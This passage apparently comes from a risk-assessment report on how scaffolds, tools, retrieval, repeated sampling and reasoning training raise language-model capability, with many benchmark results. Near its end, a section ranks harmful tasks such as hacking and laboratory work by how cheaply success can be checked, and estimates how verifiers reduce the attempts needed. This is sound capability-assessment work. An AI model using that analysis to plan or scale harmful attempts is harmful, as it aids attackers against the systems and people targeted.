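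Other results on ARC-AGI-3 show that a better scaffold can raise scores while using less computation. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) examined why GPT-5.6 Sol had scored so poorly with the benchmark's official scaffold. That scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again from a list of past moves and brief notes. The scaffold also deleted the oldest moves once the record grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced deletion with summaries, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used a sixth as many output tokens.

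OpenAI has an interest in showing its models at their best, but ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, has since found a similar effect. In September 2026, its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave two scores for OpenAI's new flagship model. Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model saves. It scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long records. Testing with the Provider Adapter also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000. Astra still scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter when its reasoning effort was set to "none".

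ARC Prize still publishes Standard scores because they compare models from different companies under the same conditions. Comparing a Standard score with one from another harness can be very misleading. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including one of TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. Astra's comparable score is 62.7%.

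These results show that frontier models benefit from scaffolds too. GPT-5.6 Sol scored between 89.6% and 97.9% with Rodionov's agents at maximum effort, higher than Astra scored with the Standard harness. The comparison is rough, because Rodionov used the public games, set his own limit on actions and let the model write and run code, but it suggests that a weaker model with a good scaffold can beat a stronger model with a poor one. As with LATS and GPT-4, though, the stronger model can use the good scaffold too.

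### What a loop can compute that a short answer cannot

Theory offers another reason to think that structure matters in its own right. The proof in *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* uses a problem equivalent to working out whether a driver can get from one junction to another on a map of one-way streets. Inside the scaffold, the model only has to look up whether a street leads directly from one junction to another. The scaffold keeps a list of the junctions reached so far, checks which others can be reached directly from them, adds those to the list and repeats. With N junctions, it needs at most N² calls to the model, or a million for 1,000 junctions.

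Without the scaffold, the model would have to answer from the whole map at once. A transformer processes its input through a fixed number of layers, so it can perform only a fixed number of steps in sequence, however long the route is. Writing out a few intermediate steps first doesn't remove this limit. The theorem also covers models that write intermediate steps whose total length grows with the logarithm of the input's length, which for a map with 1,000 junctions means a small multiple of 20 tokens. There are so few possible texts of that length that a circuit of fixed depth can check them all in parallel, so a model that writes one first still can't do more than such a circuit.

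The proof assumes that NL ⊄ TC⁰, an unproven claim about what a fixed number of parallel steps can compute. The theorem describes what happens as maps grow without limit, so it doesn't identify a map size at which a real model fails.

Reasoning models write thousands of tokens, so the theorem does not cover them. An experiment with arithmetic shows how longer working can replace a scaffold. Researchers trained small models on expressions that took 20 steps to evaluate. Some models learned to write out only the first few steps, and others nearly all of them. In the scaffold, a model proposed 16 candidates for each next step and a program that already knew the correct step picked it out, though few real tasks come with such a program. With the scaffold, even models trained on short working were highly accurate. Without it, those models were much less accurate, but accuracy jumped to match the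 scaffold's when the training covered 19 of the 20 steps.

The researchers also tried a more realistic scaffold on competition maths, using Qwen3-1.7B. In the scaffold's largest form, the model made 64 separate attempts at each problem, and another 21 calls combined them in stages into one answer. Accuracy rose from about 31% to 43.6%. When the researchers fine-tuned the same model on records of scaffolded runs, it reached only about 36% in a single pass. A 4-billion-parameter model, a little over twice the size, did better with the same fine-tuning than the smaller model did with the scaffold's 84 extra calls.

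### When a different scaffold makes little difference

METR's comparison, described earlier, found that Claude Code and Codex did not improve on its own default scaffolds, which already worked well. The task length that METR measured is called the time horizon, a term from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). METR repeatedly resampled its results to check how reliable the ranking was. Claude Code beat the simple ReAct loop in 50.7% of the samples with Claude Opus 4.5, and Codex beat the more elaborate Triframe in 14.5% with GPT-5. The GPT-5 result favours Triframe, but the difference is not statistically significant.

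A shortage of tokens doesn't seem to explain the result. METR gave Claude Opus 4.5 a budget of 8 million tokens per attempt, and raising it to 32 million for Claude Code barely changed the time horizon.

Features meant to help an agent can also hinder it. Claude Code's prompts encourage the model to keep a to-do list for long tasks. In one run, the agent worked through a four-step plan, found at the last step that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. In several other runs, it used most of its limited queries on an automated script that didn't print the results. With Codex, GPT-5 often ended its runs by offering further help, although no user was present. METR notes that people mostly use these products interactively and can step in when something goes wrong, whereas its tests ran without any human input.

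The comparison is limited partly because METR's versions of the two products were still imperfect. A model that OpenAI had trained specifically for Codex might also have done better with it, though METR doubts that this would more than double the time horizon. METR tested two very capable models, which probably make fewer of the mechanical mistakes that scaffolds can fix in small models. The hacking test results in a later section are more directly relevant to dangerous capabilities.

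Some small models also gain little. QED-Nano has only 4 billion parameters, but its developers trained it specifically to write Olympiad-level mathematical proofs. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds* tested it with the same method of combining attempts and found no clear improvement with up to seven calls per problem. Only a larger setup with 40 calls produced a clear gain.

More information in the context window can lower a model's performance. In one of Rodionov's experiments, the agent practised on seven tutorial mazes before each test maze and kept its record of them. This lowered GPT-5.5's score by 2 to 9 points, but the newer GPT-5.6 Sol improved in three of four comparisons.

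## Tools and retrieval

A search engine or a calculator gives the model information it could not have produced reliably by itself, whereas planning roles and summaries rearrange text it already has.

### How a tool call works

A language model can only write text, so it uses a tool by writing a request in a format that other software recognises. *Toolformer* (Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a sentence reporting that 400 of 1,400 participants passed a test. Where the percentage belongs, the model writes a marker, the word "Calculator" and the division 400 / 1400. When the model writes a second marker, the software pauses it, does the division and inserts 0.29 into the text. The model then continues with "29%". It doesn't have to do the arithmetic as long as it sets up the right calculation.

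To train Toolformer, the researchers had a language model insert possible requests into ordinary web text. They executed the requests and kept those whose results made the following words easier to predict. Let L⁺ be the model's prediction error when it has both the request and the result. Let L⁻ be its error without them, or with the request alone, whichever is lower. They kept a request if

L⁻ − L⁺ ≥ τ

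where τ is a fixed threshold, and then fine-tuned the model on the text with those requests in place. People had to write only a handful of examples for each tool. The method was wasteful, though, and more than a million documents produced only a few thousand useful calculator requests.

Toolformer could make one request per question in its tests, while current agents make many, in the kind of loop described in the previous section. The format of the requests still matters. In *Jan-nano Technical Report*, Dao and Vu (2025) trained a model with 4 billion parameters to write its requests in JSON, a common data format, and it did worse in a scaffold that expected Python code.

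### How retrieval works

Retrieval means finding passages relevant to a question and adding them to the model's input. Izacard, Lewis and colleagues (2022), in *Atlas*, paired a language model with a retriever, a smaller network that turns any piece of text into a list of numbers (a vector). The retriever learns to give related texts similar vectors. It scores each passage by multiplying its vector with the question's, number by number, and adding up the results:

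score = q₁d₁ + q₂d₂ + … + qₙdₙ

Here q is the question's vector and d is the passage's. The system computes the passage vectors in advance and stores them in an index, so for a new question it only has to compute one vector and search for the highest scores. Atlas's full index covered about 37 million passages from Wikipedia and 350 million from the wider web. The language model reads the 20 best passages, each alongside the question, and writes an answer.

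*Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens* (Borgeaud, Mensch et al., 2021) presents RETRO, a language model that searches a database of 1.75 trillion tokens after every 64 tokens it writes. The model retrieves passages similar to what it just wrote, along with the text that followed them in the original documents, and uses both to predict the next 64 tokens.

These indexes needed a lot of memory. Atlas's took up 587 gigabytes on graphics chips, although the researchers could compress it without serious loss to 50 gigabytes, which fits on one high-end chip. Most recent agents avoid the problem by calling an ordinary web search service. *LiteResearcher* (Qu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives its agent two commands. One sends a query and returns short extracts with web addresses, and the other opens a page and returns a summary of the parts relevant to the question.

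### Facts, calculation and feedback

An experiment with Atlas shows that retrieval can supply facts a model never stored. The researchers fine-tuned Atlas on questions whose answers change over time, such as which club a footballer plays for, using the answers for 2017 and a 2017 copy of Wikipedia. When they replaced that copy with one from 2020, without further training, Atlas gave the correct 2020 answer 53% of the time. A similar model without retrieval was correct 3% of the time.

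A calculator or a Python interpreter gives exact results, but only for the calculation it receives. *Teaching Language Models to Think in Code* (Hwang, Lee and Kang, 2026) describes models that make an arithmetic slip in their written reasoning and then copy the wrong number into a program. Python can't detect the mistake, so the program runs normally and the final answer is wrong.

Tools can also give the model feedback on its own attempts, as the failed test did in the delivery-date repair. No existing document could contain this feedback. The model benefits only if it responds sensibly to failure. Hwang and colleagues found that their model usually recovered when its first programs failed, while models trained to alternate between prose and code did much worse after such failures.

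### Early results, 2021 to 2023

Borgeaud and colleagues found that RETRO, a 7.5-billion-parameter model with retrieval, predicted text better than Jurassic-1 (178 billion parameters) and Gopher (280 billion) on most parts of the Pile, a collection drawn from many sources. On the mathematics part, it did no better than a model of about the same size without retrieval. After fine-tuning on Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches, RETRO answered 45.5% of the questions correctly, compared with 30.4% for the model without retrieval.

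Some of RETRO's advantage in predicting text came from copying, because its database overlapped with the test documents. But RETRO also had an advantage in predicting Wikipedia articles that people added or heavily edited months after the researchers collected the database.

The table compares Atlas and Toolformer with larger models that had no tools, using results from Izacard and colleagues and Schick and colleagues.

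| Smaller model | Larger model | Test | Smaller model's score | Larger model's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas (11 billion), retrieval | PaLM (540 billion) | Natural Questions | 42.4% | 39.6% |
| Atlas (11 billion), retrieval | Chinchilla (70 billion) | MMLU, exam questions in 57 subjects | 47.9% | 67.5% |
| Toolformer (6.7 billion), question-answering system | GPT-3 (175 billion) | T-REx, completing factual statements | 53.5% | 39.8% |
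| Toolformer (6.7 billion), calculator | GPT-3 (175 billion) | ASDiv, maths word problems | 40.4% | 14.0% |
| Toolformer (6.7 billion), Wikipedia search | GPT-3 (175 billion) | TriviaQA, general knowledge | 48.8% | 65.9% |

The comparison with PaLM isn't quite even, because the researchers fine-tuned Atlas on 64 example questions, whereas PaLM only had examples in its prompt. The T-REx result is less impressive than it looks, because Toolformer passed 98% of the questions to a question-answering system that was a version of Atlas, so the score largely reflects what Atlas could do. The calculator result is more convincing, because the calculator could only add, subtract, multiply and divide, and without it Toolformer scored 14.8%, about the same as GPT-3.

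### Small open models since 2025

Small models with web search can now beat much larger models without it on short factual questions. On SimpleQA, a test of such questions, Dao and Vu's 4-billion-parameter model Jan-nano scored 83.2% with search, while GPT-4.5 scored 62.5% without tools. The model that Jan-nano was built from scored 59.2% with search before any extra training, so search alone brought it close to GPT-4.5. DeepSeek's 671-billion-parameter model scored 78.2% with search, which suggests that size matters little on this test once a model can look things up.

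These are the developer's own figures, and the models did not all use the same search set-up. The test is also easy for any model that can browse. InfoQ's *OpenAI Launches BrowseComp to Benchmark AI Agents' Web Search and Deep Research* (2025) reported that models such as GPT-4o with browsing had already saturated SimpleQA.

Hwang and colleagues trained THINC-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, to do nearly all its mathematical reasoning in Python. It averaged 78.1% on five sets of competition problems, compared with 75.2% for Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking, which has 235 billion parameters and used no tools. The margins of error are 4 to 5 points, so this is a tie. Both models were limited to 32,000 tokens per attempt, which may have held back the larger model because it did all its working in prose.

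The interpreter alone did not produce this result. Before the extra training, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 65.0% without the interpreter and 62.6% with it. The improvement came after the model was fine-tuned on 12,200 solutions written by a 27-billion-parameter model and then trained with reinforcement learning on more maths problems. That training gave the model practice at both maths and using Python, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

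Running code may also help larger models less. In *AgentMath* (2025), a 1.7-billion-parameter model that could run code beat a text-only model of similar size by 3 to 9 points on three competitions. At 30 billion parameters, the model that could run code scored between half a point lower and 3 points higher than the text-only model.

Published scores for such models can depend heavily on the token budget. Microsoft Research's *rStar2-Agent* (2025) claimed frontier-level maths performance for a 14-billion-parameter model with Python. When Hwang and colleagues tested the model with a 32,000-token limit, it averaged 61.5%. Their own 4-billion-parameter starting model scored higher without tools.

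On some research tasks, small search agents can match large models that also have tools. LiteResearcher-4B scored 71.3% on GAIA, a set of practical questions for AI assistants, about the same as Claude Sonnet 4.5. On Xbench, a search test, it scored 78.0% and GPT-5 scored 77.8%.

BrowseComp is much harder. Its 1,266 questions have short answers that are difficult to find. According to *LakeQA* (2026), the question writers started from a known fact and added conditions until only that fact fitted, then checked that a few simple searches would not reveal the answer. People who worked on the questions for up to two hours solved 29% of them, according to Weights & Biases' *OpenAI's new browsing benchmark*. LiteResearcher-4B scored 27.5%, above Claude Sonnet 4.5's 19.6% but half of GPT-5's 54.9%. Other small agents score about the same, with 30.0% for RE-TRAC-4B and 31.4% for the 8-billion-parameter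 agent in *Marco DeepResearch* (2026). *SearchArt* (2026) lists much higher scores for newer frontier models, including 84.4% for GPT-5.5 and 85.9% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Training a search agent doesn't require a frontier developer's resources. *OpenSeeker* (2026) fine-tuned a 30-billion-parameter model in a single run, which was all its budget allowed. The model still beat Tongyi DeepResearch, an agent of the same size with a more elaborate training process, on the Chinese version of BrowseComp. Qu and colleagues kept their costs down by building a local copy of 32 million web pages for their agent to search and read during training. The agent made 73 million tool calls, which would have been very expensive to buy from a search company.

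### Where search goes wrong

An agent can fail at any stage of a search. *K-BrowseComp* (2026), a Korean version of the BrowseComp test, lists the stages as writing queries, finding and selecting results, interpreting information about the source, combining evidence and working out the answer.

Toolformer did poorly on TriviaQA partly because its search engine often returned irrelevant passages and Toolformer could not reword the query. Newer agents can reword queries, but the new version can be worse. Dao and Vu found that an 8-billion-parameter model tended to add date filters that removed the relevant results, and then made up an answer. It scored 62% on a sample of SimpleQA questions, while a 4-billion-parameter model that used plainer queries scored 71%.

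Models may also repeat whatever they retrieve. When Izacard and colleagues trained Atlas on answers for 2020 but had it retrieve from a 2017 copy of Wikipedia, it gave the 2017 answer half the time and the 2020 answer 4% of the time. This is useful when the retrieved pages are up to date, but a model that repeats outdated pages this often would probably repeat false ones too.

The BrowseComp-Plus test makes selecting sources harder by using a fixed collection that includes documents chosen to look relevant but not help. In *CAFE* (2026), search training raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score on this test from 4.4% to 7.7%. *SearchArt* lists a score of 70.1% for GPT-5, but *CAFE* may have marked more strictly because it counted only exact matches.

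Agents struggle with long documents even when they have found the right one. Jan-nano often stopped reading when it reached a familiar concept, and it sometimes drew the wrong conclusion from the correct document. Larger models can use more material. The smallest version of RETRO improved with up to 10 retrieved passages and the largest with up to 40, beyond which performance began to fall.

Long searches also fill the context window. LiteResearcher-4B deals with this by having a model compress each earlier step into one sentence. *RE-TRAC* (2026) reports that condensing the search history improved a 30-billion-parameter agent's performance by 8–10%. Simply discarding the history can also work. In *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), this approach scored 66.0% on 200 BrowseComp questions, close to the 68.5% achieved by several agents working together.

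Search tools can't retrieve knowledge that nobody has written down. An experienced baker can tell by touch when dough needs more kneading, but a recipe conveys only part of that skill. The benchmarks in this section can't measure how much a model lacks such unwritten knowledge, because their questions have written answers. Unwritten knowledge matters more for laboratory work, which the later section on biological and chemical weapons covers.

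### Gaps in knowledge and gaps in reasoning

Retrieval should help more with missing knowledge than with weak reasoning. A model can copy a missing fact from a page in one step, but a page that explains a method is useful only if the model can apply it.

The early results mostly fit this. Atlas beat PaLM on Natural Questions, where the answer is usually a short fact, but scored far below Chinchilla on MMLU, which also tests problem-solving. Chinchilla had about 14 times as much training compute as Atlas, but that can't fully explain the gap, because PaLM had about 50 times as much and still scored lower than Atlas on Natural Questions. RETRO's lack of improvement on mathematics also fits, although its database may have contained little useful maths.

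LiteResearcher-4B, a small model with search, scored half as much as GPT-5 on BrowseComp. It scored nearly two-thirds as much on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions (22.0% against 35.2%). The wider gap on BrowseComp is surprising because its answers are all on the web, so search should bring a small model close to a large one. Search should help less on Humanity's Last Exam, whose answers are not directly available online, according to *From Web Search towards Agentic Deep Research* (2025).

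This is probably because finding a BrowseComp answer takes a lot of reasoning. The agent has to decide which condition to search for first, keep track of several candidates and recognise when one meets every condition. Weights & Biases reports that GPT-4o scored close to zero even with browsing, while o1, a stronger reasoner, scored nearly 10% without it. Retrieval therefore makes up for missing knowledge most easily when the question itself is a good search query, as in SimpleQA.

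Calculators and interpreters can make up for some weaknesses in reasoning, because they carry out steps that the model would otherwise get wrong. A calculator nearly tripled Toolformer's score on word problems. But the model still has to turn the problem into a calculation, and the 4-billion-parameter model that became THINC-4B got no benefit from Python until its developers trained it to use the tool.

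## Repeated sampling and selection

Repeated sampling runs the same model on the same problem many times. Unlike tools, it adds no information to the model's input. The answers differ because the software picks each token partly at random. A model that nearly always fails may still succeed once in fifty attempts, which is enough for someone who can identify the successful attempt.

### The probability of at least one success

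If one attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. When attempts are independent, the probability that all k of them fail is 1 − p multiplied by itself k times. The probability that at least one succeeds is therefore

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt independently has a probability p = 0.02 of success, the probability that 100 attempts all fail is 0.98^100, or about 0.13, so pass@100 is about 87%. An even chance of at least one success takes 35 attempts, and a 99% chance takes 228.

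Nobody knows p in advance, so researchers estimate pass@k from a larger set of samples. The method dates from the HumanEval benchmark, which, according to *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025), was the first to define the measure. If c of n samples are correct, then

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k samples from n. Suppose 2 of 10 samples are correct and k is 3. Of the 120 possible groups of three, 56 contain no correct answer, so the estimate is 53%.

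Independence is a reasonable assumption when one model works on one problem with fixed settings. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, compared five separate sessions of 256 attempts per problem and found that a problem's success rate hardly changed between sessions. (Later sections cover AISI's results on resubmission and what hacking agents gain from repeated attempts.)

### Large Language Monkeys

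DeepMind's AlphaCode had already sampled up to a million programs per problem. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky et al., 2024) later measured the effect of repeated sampling across several models and tasks. Its metric, "coverage", is the fraction of problems with at least one correct sample, which equals average pass@k.

Their best-known result is on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real bugs in open-source software. Each attempt was a full agent run, in which the model explored the code and edited a file. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, a cheap open-weight model, fixed 15.9% of the bugs with one attempt each and 56% with 250 attempts each. The best single-attempt score at the time was 43%, from a system that combined GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

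The same tests both selected the successful attempt and graded it, so the 56% assumes a perfect way to pick the right answer. Someone fixing a new fault would need tests of their own. At $0.0072 each, the 250 attempts cost $1.80 per fault, about ten times the price of one Claude 3.5 Sonnet attempt with the same scaffold. Five DeepSeek attempts per fault were better value than one Claude attempt, fixing 29.6% of the faults for $10.80 in total, compared with 26.7% for $51.

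Coverage often rose by a similar number of points each time the number of samples increased tenfold. Brown and colleagues fitted most of their results with a curve that we can write as

coverage ≈ exp(−a × k^(−b))

where a and b are positive numbers that depend on the model and the task. A curve of this form through the two DeepSeek scores has a = 1.84 and b = 0.21. It gives 16%, 32% and 50% for 1, 10 and 100 attempts, and would reach 65% at 1,000 if the trend continued that far.

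Within a family of models, the curves had similar shapes but started at different points. If a small model needs ten times as many samples as a larger one to reach 20% coverage, it also needs roughly ten times as many to reach 40%. Which model has higher coverage for the same inference compute depends on the task. Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters did better than the 70-billion version on three sets of maths problems, but the larger model was almost always better on CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems.

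### Why averages mislead

An average success rate can make repeated sampling look far more effective than it is. Suppose a model has a success probability of p = 0.04 per attempt on half the tasks in a benchmark and p = 0 on the other half. Its average is 0.02, for which the formula 1 − (1 − p)^k predicts 87% coverage after k = 100 attempts. Actual coverage is 49%, and it can never exceed 50% because more attempts don't help on tasks where p = 0.

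Real benchmarks show the same pattern. Iyengar (2026) notes in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* that Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves MATH benchmark problems 27% of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts would give 96% coverage. Measured coverage is 61% because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. Bay and Yearick prove that applying the formula to an average success rate overstates coverage unless every problem is equally hard.

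This also explains the shape of the coverage curve. On any single problem, the probability that every attempt fails shrinks by a constant factor with each new one, so it should approach zero quickly. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) confirmed this in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* and showed that average coverage rises slowly because of the hardest problems. If the density of problems near p = 0 is proportional to p^(b−1), then for large k, coverage follows Brown and colleagues' curve with the same b. With b = 0.21, once coverage is high, each halving of the remaining failures takes about 27 times as many attempts.

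In practice it's hard to tell whether a model's chance of solving a problem in one attempt, p, is zero or just very small. Eight models from the Pythia family solved no CodeContests problems in 10,000 attempts each, while the share Gemma-2B solved rose from 0.02% with one attempt to 7.1% with 10,000. But 10,000 failures on a problem are still compatible with a p of up to about 0.0003. Brown and colleagues note that a model which gives every possible text some probability would eventually solve every problem. If p is one in a million, an even chance of success takes about 693,000 attempts, which would cost about $5,000 at the DeepSeek price, plus the cost of checking every answer.

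Other enhancements can move a task out of this group. In the delivery-date example, the bare model would probably have failed on every attempt. With a scaffold, p rises above zero and repeated attempts start to help.

Models tend to fail on the same problems, which limits the gain from adding a second model. Iyengar found that combining Llama-3-8B-Instruct with Gemma-7B improved results on MATH by 1.6 points. If their failures had been independent, the gain would have been 5 points. All 175 agent systems with public results on SWE-bench Verified failed to fix the same 26 of its 500 software faults.

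A model's score on a single attempt also doesn't reliably show what it can do with many attempts. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) warns that reinforcement learning can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@256.

### Finding an answer and recognising it

High coverage is useful only if someone can pick the correct answer out of the samples.

If a verifier accepts every correct answer but also 5% of wrong ones, 1,000 samples from the model with p = 0.02 will include about 20 correct answers and 980 wrong ones. The verifier will accept the 20 and about 49 of the wrong ones, so only 29% of accepted answers will be correct. The same verifier looks excellent when the model is good at the task, since 95% of accepted answers are correct at p = 0.5, compared with only 2% at p = 0.001.

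Iyengar gives a formula for submitting one accepted answer at random. Let t be the share of correct answers that the verifier accepts and f the share of wrong answers that it accepts. The probability of accepting any one sample is s = tp + f(1 − p), and after k samples

probability of submitting a correct answer = (tp ÷ s) × (1 − (1 − s)^k)

The first factor is the share of accepted answers that are correct, and the second is the probability that the verifier accepts anything at all. Taking more samples raises only the second. In the example, 10 samples give a 15% chance of submitting a correct answer and 100 samples give 29%. A million would also give 29%, even though coverage is 87% after 100 samples and keeps rising. Reducing f from 5% to 0.1% would raise the result at 100 samples to 84%.

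Rejecting correct answers is a smaller problem than accepting wrong ones. If a verifier never accepts a wrong answer but rejects half the correct ones, the user needs about twice as many samples.

### Voting, ranking and exact tests

Majority voting needs no verifier, since it submits the answer that appears most often. It can work even when most samples are wrong, as long as the wrong answers vary. In one of Bay and Yearick's data sets, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model was correct more than half the time on only 20% of problems, but the vote was correct on 45%. As the number of samples grows, the vote converges on the model's most common answer, so if 5% of samples give the correct answer and 20% share the same mistake, extra samples make the wrong result more certain. Voting also helps little with programs or long plans, because two correct ones rarely match.

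Reward-model ranking scores each answer with a second network trained to judge quality, then submits the highest-scoring one. Drawing more samples makes it more likely that a wrong answer will earn a high score. According to *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026), accuracy can fall as samples are added if the scores of wrong answers vary widely.

The table compares coverage with the accuracy of the chosen answer. The geometry results come from *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026).

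| Test and model | Samples | Coverage | Chosen answer correct | Selection method | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 100 | 82.9% | 40.5% | Voting or reward model, whichever gained most | Brown and colleagues |
| MATH, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 10,000 | 98.4% | 41.4% | Same | Brown and colleagues |
| MATH-500, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 256 | 88% | 45% | Voting | Bay and Yearick |
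| Hard geometry problems | 8 | 60.3% | 37.9% | Trained verifier | *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning* |
| Hard geometry problems | 16 | 68.9% | 38.0% | Trained verifier | *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning* |

A language model can also act as a judge, but judges tend to make the same mistakes. Iyengar examined 11,015 wrong answers to maths problems and found that a third of them were each accepted by at least six of eight judges. Taking the majority of nine judgements instead of a single one increased the share of wrong answers accepted from 50.7% to 53.4%, but on GPQA's science questions it helped by up to 4.8 points.

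Better verifiers can make selection more accurate, though not on every benchmark. Weaver, the method in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025), combines many weak verifiers into one score. In Iyengar's comparison, the answer with the highest Weaver score was correct on 86–93% of the maths problems, compared with about 81% for selection by judges. On GPQA, Weaver's accuracy was about 43%, worse than using one judgement per answer. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) reports that finer scoring scales, repeated evaluation and separate criteria improve selection on long agent tasks.

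Exact tests avoid the problem. A proof checker accepts a formal proof only if every step follows, so any increase in coverage means more problems solved. Software tests are less reliable because they check only the cases someone thought to include. They can also reject correct solutions. In CodeContests, the tests for 35 of 122 problems failed at least one solution that was supposed to be correct.

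### Imperfect tests and weaker models

In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) asked whether a weaker model could match a stronger one by writing programs until one passed the tests. They used HumanEval's original tests as the verifier, then ran the accepted programs through HumanEval+, a much more thorough set. One problem asks for a function that returns the positive numbers in a list. A faulty solution turned decimals into whole numbers, but passed the original tests because they contained only whole numbers.

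A larger share of the weaker models' accepted programs were false positives of this kind. If a strong model's first attempt is correct more often than a weak model's accepted programs are, no amount of resampling will let the weak model match it. Several of the models tested fell short of GPT-4o for this reason. The effect came mostly from problems with poor tests, so better tests would raise the accuracy that weaker models can reach by resampling.

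Stroebl and colleagues also considered the harm done by false positives, which are wrong answers that pass. When a false positive did four times as much harm as a correct answer did good, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models tested, even if computation was free. When the harm was great enough, it was best to make no attempts. Models solve the easy problems within a few attempts, so an answer that first passes after many attempts probably belongs to a hard problem, where false positives are more common. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) reports the same pattern in mathematics.

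In Iyengar's retest across 17 models on HumanEval, the original tests accepted a larger share of stronger models' wrong programs, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. Iyengar calls this a replication, but it measures the share of wrong programs that the tests accept, whereas Stroebl and colleagues measured the share of accepted programs that are wrong. Both results can be true, despite seeming to conflict, because a strong model writes few wrong programs. If GPT-4o were correct 90% of the time and Vicuna-7B 10%, Iyengar's rates would make about 3% of GPT-4o's accepted programs wrong and 12% of Vicuna's.

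Additional samples help for longer when tests rarely accept wrong programs. On CodeContests, Iyengar used the few example tests published with each problem to choose among programs from Llama 3 and Gemma models. Success rose from 2.9% with a budget equal to four samples from the 8-billion-parameter Llama to 15.3% with a budget equal to 256 such samples.

The main findings of 2024 have therefore held up, but with less new evidence than the number of papers suggests. Schaeffer and colleagues, Bay and Yearick, and Iyengar all reanalysed samples that Brown and colleagues had released, from models that are now old. The geometry study is more independent. It found large gaps between coverage and selection with Qwen3-8B as well as with older models.

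### Which dangerous tasks are cheap to check

Repeated sampling is more useful to someone planning harm when they can recognise success quickly and reliably, and can try again after a failure. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) argue that hacking is unusually well suited to repeated sampling because a successful attack usually gives a clear sign, such as access to hidden data. They distinguish between settings that an attacker can reset, such as a copy of a program on their own machine, and settings where earlier attempts affect later ones, such as a login page that locks the account after several failures. They assume that the attacker gets only one attempt in the second kind of setting.

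The table extends this ordering to other kinds of work. The times are rough.

| Task | How success shows | Time per check | Room for repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a flaw in a private copy of a program | The attack runs or fails | Seconds to minutes | As many as the budget allows |
| Breaking into a live system | Access or refusal | Seconds to minutes | Few, since failures can alert defenders |
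| Writing a plan that nobody can test | A person or model judges it | Minutes to hours | Many, but the judge's mistakes set a ceiling |
| Laboratory work | An experiment gives the intended result | Days to weeks | Few, since each uses materials and skilled time |

A hundred one-minute checks take less than two hours. A hundred experiments of three weeks each, done one after another, take almost six years.

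An unreliable verifier that is easy to run could still reduce the number of experiments by filtering the proposals first. If 2% of proposals work (p = 0.02), testing them at random would take 50 experiments on average to find one that works. The verifier that accepts 5% of wrong answers would cut the average to between three and four. The judges in Iyengar's maths experiment were much less selective, accepting 93% of correct answers and 51% of wrong ones. At those rates, the average would be about 28 experiments.

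## Small open models that reason at length

A reasoning model uses its token budget for one long attempt instead of many separate answers, and can find and fix its own mistakes before it answers. OpenAI released the first such models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. By January 2025, open-weight models small enough to run on a single graphics card could also reason this way.

### Why longer working helps

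Writing out its reasoning gives a model more steps of computation than a short answer would, and keeps intermediate results in the context window, where the model can use them in later steps.

Suppose the question is how many numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 3 or 5. A model that answers at once may add the 33 multiples of 3 to the 20 multiples of 5 and reply "53". A reasoning model can break the problem into the same two counts, then check the method on a smaller case. For the numbers up to 15, the method gives 8, but the correct answer is 7, because the method counts 15 twice. The model then backtracks, subtracts the 6 multiples of 15 from 53 and answers 47.

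Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 27B* compares an open-weight model's performance with and without reasoning. On the benchmarking company's index of nine tests, the model scored 10 with reasoning switched off, 16 at low effort and 20 at the highest setting. The average time per task rose from 13 to 29 minutes.

### Reinforcement learning on checkable answers

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, published a detailed training recipe in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Its researchers took a base model with 671 billion parameters and repeated these steps:

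1. The model writes 16 solutions to a problem with a known answer.
2. A program checks each final answer, or runs the code against tests, and assigns a reward. A smaller check confirms that the solution has the right format.
3. The training software compares each solution's reward with the average for the group.
4. It adjusts the weights to make the better solutions more likely and the worse ones less likely.

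The comparison in step 3 uses the formula

advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

If we ignore the format check and 4 of the 16 solutions are correct, each correct one has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 are wrong, they all get the same reward and the model learns nothing from that problem.

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero without grading its working. During 10,400 training steps, the model wrote about 5.3 million solutions, and its score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its solutions grew much longer, and it wrote "wait" more often as it went back over earlier reasoning. To produce the finished R1, DeepSeek added example solutions and further training, partly because R1-Zero's working was hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese with English.

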